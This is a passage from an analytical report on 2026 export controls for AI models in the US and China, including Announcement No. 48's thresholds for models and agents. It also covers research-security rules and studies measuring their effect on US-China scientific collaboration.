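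The only known court challenge to the letter came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in the federal court in Washington, DC, to have the order set aside. The Next Web (2026) reports that it also signalled it would seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said it had a contractual right to use the model. It also told the court that losing access was threatening its survival.

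Legion mainly argued that no statute gave the government this power. That was a sensible choice because a court can still hear a claim that an agency acted entirely outside its authority, even though the 2018 statute shields export decisions from most ordinary court review. Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Commerce could have answered that it had restricted two products of one company, not the AI industry. Legion could have replied that the same reasoning would let Commerce shut down any American online service that foreigners use.

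The complaint also argued that an AI model's output counts as "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from most financial sanctions. This argument mattered less because the letter relied on the export control statute, not the sanctions law. It would have become important if the government had tried to defend the order under its sanctions powers, which the Treasury already uses to restrict some cloud services to Russia.

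No judge ruled on the dispute. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case "was never just about Legion" and that other companies building on American AI faced the same threat. Lutnick's announcement gave lower diversion risks as the reason for withdrawing the controls. It did not concede that Commerce had lacked the power to impose them, so the department could try the same legal theory again.

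### The executive order of 2 June

The letter was especially surprising because President Trump had signed an executive order ten days earlier that promised a voluntary approach. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told several agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cybersecurity abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that the government would help select and that would get the model before the public.

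Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Another Just Security article argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without relying on a statute. The disclaimer did not forbid the June letter, because it limits only what officials can do under that section and Commerce claimed a separate power under the 2018 statute. Anthropic was still subject to a compulsory licence within days of the order.

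### Releases to trusted partners

OpenAI restricted its next model, GPT-5.6, without receiving any known export control letter. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked it to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the American government had asked a domestic AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and announced the limited release on 26 June. Hours later, Anthropic announced that it could offer Mythos 5 to its own approved group, according to AP (2026).

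During OpenAI's preview, the government approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Next Web (2026). This went further than the letter to Anthropic in that it restricted Americans directly. An export control does not stop Americans from using an American product at home, and Anthropic cut off American users only because it could not tell them apart from foreigners. Because OpenAI had agreed to a request, customers also had no licence decision to challenge.

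According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it did not want this to become the "long-term default" and that it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process for future model releases". The company made GPT-5.6 generally available in July. An essay for the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary order had in practice created an involuntary approval system. That fairly describes late June, when the two leading American developers were waiting for officials to say who could use their newest models.

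### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had completed the framework by the order's deadline of 1 August, but did not publish it. Officials described it to companies at a meeting on 4 August. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft by then, but Semafor's sources said that those three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details.

Most of what is known comes from people at White House meetings who spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer must keep the model in a secure environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, so no single office is responsible for the result.

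Under the framework, a developer now knows roughly how long a review takes and what security it must provide. But a developer outside the meetings cannot tell whether its model is covered, because the tests and thresholds are classified. The framework also doesn't appear to remove the threat behind the June letter, since Commerce might still send a letter after launch to a company that declines a voluntary review. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. That may prove right, but no developer is publicly known to have refused a review, so it isn't clear how the government would respond.

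In September, after the campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the framework, the government released 132 pages of records. The records revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the White House had still not published the framework on 13 October. It lists whether developers may share models with foreign governments as one of the unknowns.

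Critics have proposed more open procedures. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could set public technical limits through the temporary part of its control list, which the bureau used for satellite-imagery software in 2020. Companies would then know in advance which models needed a licence. Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency that could act within 72 hours in an emergency but would have to justify any restriction in writing within 30 days. It could order a fix or narrower access before resorting to a shutdown. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, provided a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. Officials would still have to make difficult technical judgements quickly under these proposals, but companies and courts could see their reasons.

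## China's technology export rules and the 2026 draft on AI

While the White House kept its framework for reviewing new AI models secret, the Chinese government published numerical tests for its own. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed controls on exporting 23 AI technologies, including the core technology of the largest models. They plan to add the technologies to a catalogue that dates from 2001 and gave the government a say over the sale of TikTok in 2020.

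### Two sets of rules

The Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export mainly covers know-how, not finished goods. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025) translates MOFCOM's account of how the catalogue works. Nobody may export prohibited technologies, and exporting restricted ones requires a licence. Companies may export other technologies without a licence but must register the contract. An export is any transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment or economic and technological cooperation, so it can include licensing a patent or contributing know-how to a foreign joint venture.

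Licensing has two stages. A company must get a letter of intent from the government before it can hold substantive negotiations with the foreign side, so officials can stop a deal before the parties have agreed on terms. Once the company has signed a contract, it applies for the licence.

The catalogue protects economic interests as well as national security. Until July 2025, for example, it banned the export of traditional Chinese building techniques. The Export Control Law, in force since 1 December 2020, is closer to the American and European systems. It covers arms, nuclear items and dual-use items, including the related technical data. It also applies when a Chinese citizen or organisation supplies a controlled item to a foreign organisation or individual. The law does not require the item to leave China in such cases, so officials could use it much as BIS uses the deemed-export rule.

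The law firm Zhong Lun's *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes several new ways MOFCOM used the Export Control Law. In January, MOFCOM imposed controls on all dual-use items going to Japan for military users or purposes, including Chinese-origin items that someone in a third country passes on. In June, it set up a system for reporting violations involving strategic minerals, and people who give their real names may receive rewards. Reportable violations include illegally transferring mineral technology through joint research, employment or consultancy.

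### The TikTok sale of 2020

In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Microsoft and Oracle were among the bidders. On 28 August the two Chinese ministries published their first revision of the catalogue in twelve years, with immediate effect. They changed 53 entries and added 23 restricted technologies. One was "personalised information push services based on data analysis", which describes the algorithm that picks a TikTok user's next video.

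The entry did not name TikTok. But the next day Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told the state news agency Xinhua that ByteDance might need a licence and should consider suspending its talks. He argued that TikTok's service abroad relied on technology from China, so a buyer would need code from there and probably ongoing technical help. ByteDance promised to follow the new rules strictly.

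In September ByteDance turned down Microsoft's bid. It proposed that Oracle host American users' data and inspect the code, while ByteDance kept the algorithm. The new entry was probably not the only reason ByteDance kept it. The company also had a strong commercial motive to hold on to its most valuable technology, and American courts blocked Trump's planned ban on the app later that year. But the entry gave the Chinese government a veto that long outlasted the 2020 talks. When ByteDance handed control of the American business to a new company in January 2026, it kept just under 20% of the shares and licensed the algorithm, which the new company was to retrain on American users' data. Licensing Chinese technology for use abroad counts as an export under the catalogue, and Chinese officials had said they would review it as one.

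### Later revisions and the Manus deal

The ministries shortened the catalogue from 164 entries to 134 in December 2023 but added a ban on exporting technology for making rare-earth magnets. In July 2025 they restricted technology for making battery cathode materials (CGTN, *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls*, 2025) and tightened entries on extracting lithium and gallium. China led the world in most of these industries, and the government was now using the catalogue to keep that lead, whereas many earlier entries had protected traditional crafts.

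A company can also take technology abroad by relocating. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*, describes the case of Manus. In the spring of 2025, Manus released a popular AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks for a user. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore, and in December Meta agreed to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese agencies started investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the purchase, and in August Manus said it would stay independent. A research institute at Fudan University in Shanghai called the company's route "bath-style" expansion, meaning it had first tried to wash off its Chinese origin.

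New State Council provisions on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026. Zhong Lun explains that under Article 13, technology a Chinese company transfers as part of an investment abroad must comply with the catalogue, whether the company licenses it, provides it as a technical service or contributes it in return for shares. Article 15 adds a national security review for investments involving sensitive technology or data, and officials can order a company to sell its stake. A company following Manus's route would now face these rules as well as the review of the foreign buyer.

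### What Announcement No. 48 proposes

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials were discussing export restrictions with AI companies. RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) relays that the restrictions might cover both closed and open-weight models, and that leaking a Chinese company's model technology might become an offence under the National Security Law of 2015. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) says the plan mirrors the American controls on Anthropic's models. Chinese officials also had their own reasons for considering restrictions. According to RANE, GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws.

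People in the industry reportedly warned regulators about the effects of tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. The government seems to have listened to some of them. Two lawyers who took part in the discussions said officials kept adjusting the technical limits and adopted many of the companies' suggestions, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, was defending the policy, but the many concessions in the draft make the lawyers' description believable.

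The result was Announcement No. 48, in which MOFCOM (2026) and the science ministry proposed 40 additions to the catalogue. Twenty-three concern AI, twelve solar power and five biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit the export of 14 of the technologies and restrict the other 26. These are the main proposals on AI, as Rong, Yuyuan Tantian and Chinese news reports describe them:

| Technology | Proposed status |
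|---|---|
| Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Prohibited |
| Models trained on "important data" and then offered as a service | Restricted |
| Core technology of large models that meet any one of three tests | Restricted |
| High-performing AI agents | Restricted |
| High-performing agents specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |
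| Using AI to generate and mutate malicious code | Prohibited |
| Using AI to help find software flaws | Restricted |
| Designing AI chips, and linking them at high speed in large clusters | Restricted |

The two data categories come from China's Data Security Law of 2021. Core data concerns matters such as national security and the "lifelines" of the economy. Important data is a wider category, covering data whose leak could harm security, the economy or public health. A model of any size trained on either kind of data would fall under the controls. A small medical model could therefore need a licence if officials classed the hospital records it was trained on as important data.

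The limits for agents are unusually detailed. One entry covers technology that lets an agent choose among at least 200 outside tools, pick the right one at least 90% of the time and combine three or more with the same success rate. Another covers at least 60 agents working together, with further limits on speed and consistency. A company can check these numbers, but the result depends heavily on the test. The same agent might score 92% on simple office tasks and 70% on difficult programming.

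The entry on finding software flaws could hamper defenders much as the 2013 Wassenaar control on intrusion software did. Chinese rules in force since September 2021 already bar researchers from giving details of an undisclosed flaw to anyone abroad except the company that makes the product.

MOFCOM called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links it to competition with Washington. Cui Fan did so less directly when he said in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that regular updates could stop others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies. He had made a similar argument about TikTok six years earlier.

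### Applying the three tests

Under the draft, the core technology of a large model needs a licence if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- the developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ operations, the figure in the abandoned American control on model weights;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Science and Technology Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026). It therefore meets the second condition, and a model needs to meet only one.

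The parameter test is likely to matter more in China than the test of training compute. Chinese developers are short of chips, and many build models that use only a small part of the network for each piece of text. If a model of Kimi K3's size used 50 billion parameters per token, its developer would need this much text to reach the compute limit:

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 50 billion) ≈ 333 trillion tokens

That is more than twenty times what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The parameter test covers such a model, which the compute test alone would not cover. But parameter count is a poor measure of ability, and a developer could stay just below the limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

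The ranking test covers strong models that the other two miss. Rong applies the draft to four current models:

| Model | Parameters | Condition met | Weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Size | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-Max | More than 2 trillion | Size | Yes, for the open version |
| ERNIE 5.0 | More than 2 trillion | Size | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Top-ten ranking | Yes |

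The ranking is also the hardest condition for a company to check. Benchmarks rank the same models differently, and a rival's new release can push a model from tenth place to eleventh. A developer negotiating a six-month licensing deal would want to know which ranking the officials use and on what date they check it.

Of the four, Rong expects the restrictions to affect only ERNIE 5.0 in practice, because technology that is already public is exempt. But the exemption does not cover anything the other developers have kept private. Moonshot has published Kimi K3's weights, for example, but if any unpublished training methods count as "core technology", it would need a licence to transfer them to a laboratory in Singapore.

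### A draft and a duty already in force

The additions to the catalogue are still a proposal. The public could comment until 15 November 2026, and the ministries then have to issue a final text. The previous revision took just over six months, from a draft on 2 January 2025 to publication on 15 July, so a final version before the end of 2026 would be unusually quick.

Companies have had a separate duty since the day of the announcement. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, they must register with MOFCOM before exporting any of the 40 technologies, including exports already under way. The duty applies when a company:

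1. transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent;
2. licenses technology in China for use abroad;
3. comes under a foreign owner or controller, if it owns the technology;
4. receives a notice from MOFCOM requiring registration in some other case.

The third item would cover a deal like Meta's purchase of Manus if the technology were still in Chinese hands. The fourth resembles an American is-informed letter because officials can extend the duty by notice, but it requires registration rather than a licence.

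Exporters must give the names of both parties, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected value. They must decide for themselves whether their technology has to be registered, according to Yicai's *对拟增列的技术实施出口前登记管理的主要考虑和具体要求是什么* (2026). Careful companies will probably register when in doubt, since filling in a form is easier than a dispute with the ministry. MOFCOM will then know fairly completely which Chinese AI technology goes abroad, and to whom, before it has to decide on the final limits.

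According to Yuyuan Tantian, two leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered by 22 October and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so registration did not give the company its first access to foreign markets.

### Why using an app is not an export

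Xie and Huang (2026) report for Xinhua, in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, that MOFCOM's spokesperson said the draft's controls depend on whether restricted technology moves from inside China to abroad. A foreigner who asks a Chinese model a question does not receive restricted technology under the draft. When a customer in Jakarta uses a model through a website or an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another), the weights stay on the company's servers. If the company instead installs the model on the customer's own servers, the weights go to Jakarta, where the customer can copy, study or further train them.

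For a model that meets one of the three tests, MOFCOM's text and answers lead to these results:

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an app, website or API | Not an export of the model's technology |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | Not an export of the model's technology |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Export, but officials can issue an automatic licence |
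| Installs unpublished weights on a foreign customer's servers | Export that needs an ordinary licence |

By contrast, the American letter of June 2026 required a licence for any foreign person to use Anthropic's two models, even though the company kept the weights.

The exemption for users' devices does not fit the spokesperson's principle very well, because a program that runs on a phone in Jakarta puts a set of weights there. The exemption probably exists because these versions are much smaller. Kimi K3's weights would take up 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits each, which no phone can hold, and a model cut down to fit would be far less capable. But the exemption depends on the word "lightweight", and a powerful office computer can hold a much larger model than a phone.

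The line also suits Chinese companies commercially, because they can keep selling access to users around the world and a foreign competitor cannot simply take over the model. However, the line does nothing to prevent distillation.

### What the draft means for open-weight releases

MOFCOM's announcement excludes AI technology already in the public domain through open source or academic papers. This protects people who use Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro today. It is less clear whether a company needs permission to publish a new model for the first time.

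Rong treats a full open release as enough to exempt a model from the restrictions in practice. Under this interpretation, the draft works like the American exemption for published information. Global Times gives the same impression because it mentions only the exclusion for public technology.

MOFCOM's answers to reporters, however, suggest that publishing a model does not immediately take it outside the rules. They list open-sourcing AI technology among the exports that qualify for automatic licences, along with joint research using foreign resources and work on international standards. The spokesperson said that companies could "basically" export as soon as they had filed. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) draws the same distinction between models already published, which are outside the rules, and future releases, which are eligible for automatic licences. China Daily's *Draft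 revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) also lists open-source releases among the exports with streamlined procedures.

The second reading is better. It is supported by Yuyuan Tantian's account, which presents the open releases of DeepSeek and MiniMax as something the companies completed after registering. It also fits the duty to register when licensing technology for use abroad, because DeepSeek publishes V4-Pro under the MIT licence, which lets anyone in the world use it. The main argument against this reading is that an export is defined as a transfer through trade, investment or cooperation, which is an odd description of putting a free file on the internet. The ministries could settle the question by adding a sentence to the final text.

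In Chinese trade law, an automatic licence is normally a way to monitor exports, and officials grant it to anyone who applies properly. If they treat open models the same way, releases might be only slightly slower, but a company would have to tell the government about a model before anyone could download it. Officials worried about a particular model could then ask for changes or a delay before its release. They could also withdraw the automatic procedure later without having to argue that publication is an export, because the catalogue would already treat it as one.

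A company cannot get a licence to export a prohibited technology, so a developer that had trained a model on core data could presumably not publish the weights at all. If a company published a restricted model without a licence, the technology might afterwards count as "already" public. Everyone else would then be free to use it, but that would probably not excuse the company.

MOFCOM excludes academic papers that have already been published. Its list of automatic licences mentions open-sourcing but not papers, so on a strict reading, a Chinese laboratory might need an ordinary licence before publishing the training method behind a top-ten model. MOFCOM probably did not intend this, since it says it wants to encourage international exchange, and its list is open-ended. However, the Dutch bird flu case shows that officials can apply a strict reading years after they adopt a rule.

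The biomedical proposals go further than the Dutch government did. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the draft would prohibit exporting technology for genetically modifying dangerous microbes and for strengthening their traits through directed serial passage, in which researchers pass a microbe from one host or culture to the next and select for the change they want. Fouchier's group used both methods on H5N1. The Dutch government could give him a licence, but a Chinese virologist could not apply for one if officials treated a manuscript sent abroad as an export. In its announcement, MOFCOM states the exclusion for published papers only in the passage on AI, so biologists may not be able to rely on it.

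### Limits on data and scholarly databases

China also restricts information through its data laws, which apply separately from export control. Since September 2022 organisations have had to pass a government security assessment before sending important data or large amounts of personal information abroad. In March 2024 the government exempted data from academic cooperation, provided it contains neither. Zhong Lun notes that data sent abroad as part of an investment may have to satisfy both the data rules and the export rules. In the spring of 2023 CNKI, the country's main academic database, cited the assessment rules when it told foreign universities that it was suspending access to dissertations, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks. Most of these documents had been available abroad for years, and readers inside China could still open them. American and European export law exempts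 public knowledge, but China's data rules can block foreign access to documents that remain open to readers inside the country.

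## Research security rules and their measured effects on collaboration

Governments also restrict who may take part in research and who may pay for it. These research security rules have no exemption for public knowledge, so an American biologist who publishes everything she discovers may still lose her grant for not disclosing a second job in Shanghai. Most statistical research on how American policy affects scientific ties with China concerns these rules and the hostility that came with them, not export controls.

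### The China Initiative and the NIH investigations

The US Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter Chinese economic espionage. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases. According to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*, prosecutors charged about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin. They usually accused academics of hiding from American agencies that they had Chinese jobs or funding, not of stealing secrets.

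The best-known defendant in the US Justice Department's China Initiative was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed after his arrest in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later. The department ended the programme on 23 February 2022 but continued to investigate similar cases under a broader strategy.

In August 2018 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign funding. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) reports that NIH investigations had reached at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions by July 2021, and that 90% of the disclosed cases involved China. *Science* reported in 2023 that 103 of the 246 scientists named in NIH letters had lost their jobs.

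Few of these cases went to court. The NIH wrote to a scientist's university, which then had to weigh keeping one employee against the risk of losing all its NIH grants. A similar imbalance led IEEE to exclude Huawei's reviewers. *Pandora's Box*, an article on politics in health research, reports that Monica Bertagnolli, who became the NIH's director in 2023, later said government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers.

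### Disclosure, vetting and lists of institutions

In January 2021, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which required federal agencies to make grant applicants disclose outside jobs, other funding and any part in a foreign government's recruitment programme for scientists. Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money must also run a research security programme, with training on subjects such as foreign travel and export controls. A 2022 law barred members of "malign" recruitment programmes run by China and a few other countries from federally funded projects.

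Since 2007 Britain has screened many foreign postgraduates in science and engineering, who need a government certificate before they can apply for a visa. It extended the scheme to researchers in 2021. Citizens of the EU, the United States and some other allies are exempt. The scheme partly serves the purpose of a deemed-export rule, which Britain lacks. According to the Guardian, officials refused 1,104 people in 2022, up from 13 in 2016, partly because the scheme's scope had widened. Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has ‘chilling effect’ on collaboration* (2026), published shortly before a new government strategy was due, describes academics' criticism of tighter British measures.

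In January 2024 Canada published a list of 11 sensitive research fields, including AI and quantum science, and a list of 103 research organisations in China, Iran and Russia. Since May 2024 the main federal funding agencies have refused to fund work that advances a listed field if anyone on the project holds a post at, or receives money from, a listed organisation. Canadian researchers can check a potential partner against the list before applying, whereas American applicants must disclose foreign ties under NSPM-33 without always knowing how officials will judge those ties.

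### New American limits in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the NIH stopped giving institutions in China, Russia, Iran and three other countries access to its databases of individuals' genetic and health records. Researchers anywhere could previously apply for access. The ban depends on where the institution is, so a Chinese citizen at a university in Ohio can still apply, but an American working in Beijing cannot.

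A Justice Department rule took effect the same month. It restricts data sales, jobs and investments that would give the same six countries, or people and companies linked to them, access to large sets of Americans' sensitive data. A set of human genomes counts as large if it covers more than 100 people, even with the names removed. Work under a federal grant is exempt, so privately funded studies are more exposed, which is the reverse of the usual pattern in research security. Universities are still working out what to do. UCLA did not announce a review process for sharing data with the countries concerned until October 2026, according to the Daily Bruin's *UCLA to limit data sharing with ‘countries of concern’* (2026).

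In July 2026, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, made a larger change by announcing that its grants could no longer pay for work with organisations on American restricted lists, or with their employees. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the NSF had previously decided such cases one by one.

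Export law still lets an American chemist write a paper with a colleague at a Chinese university on the Entity List, as long as they exchange nothing controlled. Under the new policy, she cannot use NSF money for it. The fundamental research exemption doesn't help her because it applies to export licence requirements, and the policy is a condition on NSF funding.

The Pentagon keeps its own list of foreign institutions of concern, called the 1286 list after a section of a 2018 defence law. In the summer of 2026 it added some of China's most prominent universities, according to China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026).

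Since 2011, a law called the Wolf Amendment has barred scientists from using NASA money for bilateral work with China. In May 2026, the White House's Office of Management and Budget proposed a rule that would in effect extend that ban to every federal agency, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026). The rule would also give political appointees the final say on grants (Vergano, *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say*, 2026).

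The proposal drew nearly half a million comments, and about 88% of the 50,000 the Post analysed were negative. Critics quoted in China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) warned of a "near-complete decoupling" of the two countries' scientists. Congress has barred the office from finishing the rule before 11 December 2026. AIBS, an association of American biologists, says in its appeal *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* that the NSF has removed the parts of its draft guidance that rested only on the proposal, but that other agencies are still copying pieces of the proposal.

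### How many papers the two countries write together

Clarivate's *Global research collaboration is changing* (2025) reports that the number of joint papers by American and Chinese scientists in the Web of Science, a large database of journals, has been falling since 2019. China's total output rose over the same period. It published more than 878,000 papers in 2024, about 163,000 (19%) of them with foreign co-authors. A Springer Nature analysis of 2013 to 2023, reported in Scientific American, also attributes the decline in China's foreign collaboration mainly to reduced collaboration with the United States.

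The fall in collaboration is steepest in fields with military or commercial importance. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by ASPI, an Australian think tank that tracks 74 critical technologies, puts the peak in 2019. Americans now take part in about a quarter of China's international collaborations in these fields, down from more than half ten years earlier, according to Kan and Meghjani's *US-China tension fuels decoupling in tech research, study shows*. The United States is still China's largest partner.

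ASPI also measures "collaboration intensity", the share of joint papers in total output, and finds that it is back at its 2005 level. This measure can exaggerate a decline because it falls whenever total output grows faster than the number of joint papers. If two countries write 100 joint papers out of 1,000 in one year and 110 out of 2,000 some years later, intensity falls from 10% to 5.5% even though they are writing more papers together.

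Counts of joint US-China AI papers differ even in the direction of change. Stanford's annual AI report found about 9,660 in 2021, down from more than 10,000 in 2020, according to Feng's *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war*. ETO, a research-tracking project, found a rise of about 3% between the same two years. Databases include different conferences and define AI differently, so small changes from year to year mean little.

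Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 and found that collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, after which the network split into two camps. Joint work at NeurIPS is scarce but continues. Knight, writing in WIRED, found that American and Chinese laboratories worked together on 141 of 5,290 papers (2.7%), compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0%) in 2024. Researchers can also build on published work from the other country without a co-author there, and Knight found that 106 Chinese papers used Llama, Meta's open-weight model.

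Part of the fall in joint papers may also reflect a change in the affiliations scientists list. A paper written by one scientist with posts in Ohio and Wuhan can count as a US-China collaboration. If she gives up the Wuhan post because disclosing it has become risky, the count falls, even if she still talks to the same people. *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) found fewer authors with posts in both countries. It attributes most of the early drop in joint papers to Chinese and Chinese-American scholars working less with colleagues in China, but says this needs more study.

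### American scientists with Chinese collaborators

Jia and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the NIH investigations on American life scientists who led research groups. They compared 35,140 who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries. They used a difference-in-differences method, assuming that both groups would have changed at the same rate after 2018 without the investigations.

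These are the average citations to the papers that each scientist published in a year:

| Group | 2015 to 2018 | 2019 to 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authors in China | 383.8 | 147.4 | −62% |
| Foreign co-authors elsewhere | 114.0 | 47.9 | −58% |

Both figures fall steeply because newer papers have had less time to be cited. If the first group had also fallen by 58%, its average would have been about 161. Its actual average was about 9% lower, and the gap is 10.5% after adjustments for earlier productivity and Asian descent. The number of biomedical papers fell by only about 2%.

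The citation figure is harder to interpret than the count of papers because Jia and colleagues could not tell whether the work got worse or other scientists became less willing to cite it. Scientists who collaborate with China probably have more readers there, so a change in Chinese citation habits would affect them most.

The decline was also about the same at universities with and without publicly reported investigations. This could mean that fear spread well beyond the people under investigation, and the team's interviews with 12 scientists support this. Most were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions, and several said they had lost access to laboratories, machines or students they relied on. The similar decline could also mean that something other than the investigations was partly responsible.

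*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined funding across all of science and engineering, including computing. The study matched 6,926 scientists in the United States who had published at least three papers with Chinese colleagues with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign collaborators were elsewhere. After 2018, the first group received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the second. By the end of 2021, 92% of the first group were still publishing, compared with 95% of the second. Those who stopped were concentrated in engineering, computing, mathematics and the physical sciences.

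Li and colleagues counted grants won, so the gap may reflect scientists who stopped applying as well as those whom agencies turned down. Many scientists changed subject. Gang Chen, for example, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Scientists who switched lost less funding on average, but switching did not protect scientists of Asian descent, younger scientists or people in the most sensitive fields, such as nanotechnology and digital hardware.

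### Researchers in China

The same break in collaboration also affected scientists in China. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compares 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on American co-authors with 17,858 who had relied on European ones, excluding anyone who had worked with both. After 2018, the American-linked group's citations fell by 6% relative to the European-linked group's, and its papers in top journals fell by about 9%. The total number of papers fell only slightly.

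These researchers found new co-authors as often as before, but the new ones had weaker citation records. Losing an American partner also reduced output by more than the partner's share of the work. When a four-author team lost one member, the estimated loss was about a whole paper rather than a quarter of one, meaning that the paper was not written or did not reach a top journal.

Aghion and colleagues then roughly estimated the effect on China as a whole. They calculate that without the American restrictions of 2018, Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 top-journal papers in 2021 instead of 60,000, but only about 4% more papers in total. The top-journal estimate relies on the strong assumption that losses among a selected group apply in the same proportion to everyone who lost an American co-author. A rival study with a similar design, which they discuss, found a considerably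 smaller effect. Both studies found harm to Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

None of these studies isolates the effect of putting a Chinese university on the Entity List. A listing's immediate consequences are sometimes easy to see. After BIS listed the Harbin Institute of Technology in 2020, the American company that makes MATLAB, a program engineers use for calculations and simulations, cut off the university's access. The listing's effect on the university's research is much harder to separate from everything else that happened that year.

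### Students and scientists of Chinese descent

Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, examined where people go as well as what they publish. They used online CVs from 129,223 doctoral students and inferred from names which were ethnically Chinese. After 2016 these students became 3.5 percentage points less likely, relative to other students, to enter an American doctoral programme. The average was 24%, so this is a fall of about 15%. The fall was larger among graduates of top universities. They found no rise in enrolment in China, and many of the students appear to have chosen other English-speaking countries.

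Ethnically Chinese graduates of American universities also became about 4% less likely to take their first job in the United States. Established US-based researchers with Chinese names published about 8% fewer papers than matched colleagues and were 10% more likely to stop publishing. The decline extended to people with no visible professional ties to China and, more weakly, to people with Chinese surnames and non-Chinese first names, many of whom were probably born in the United States.

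Measured against British papers, the share of Chinese teams' references that went to American papers fell by about 6.5%. American teams cited Chinese work as much as before. The change in Chinese citations may therefore explain some of the fall in citations that Jia and colleagues measured.

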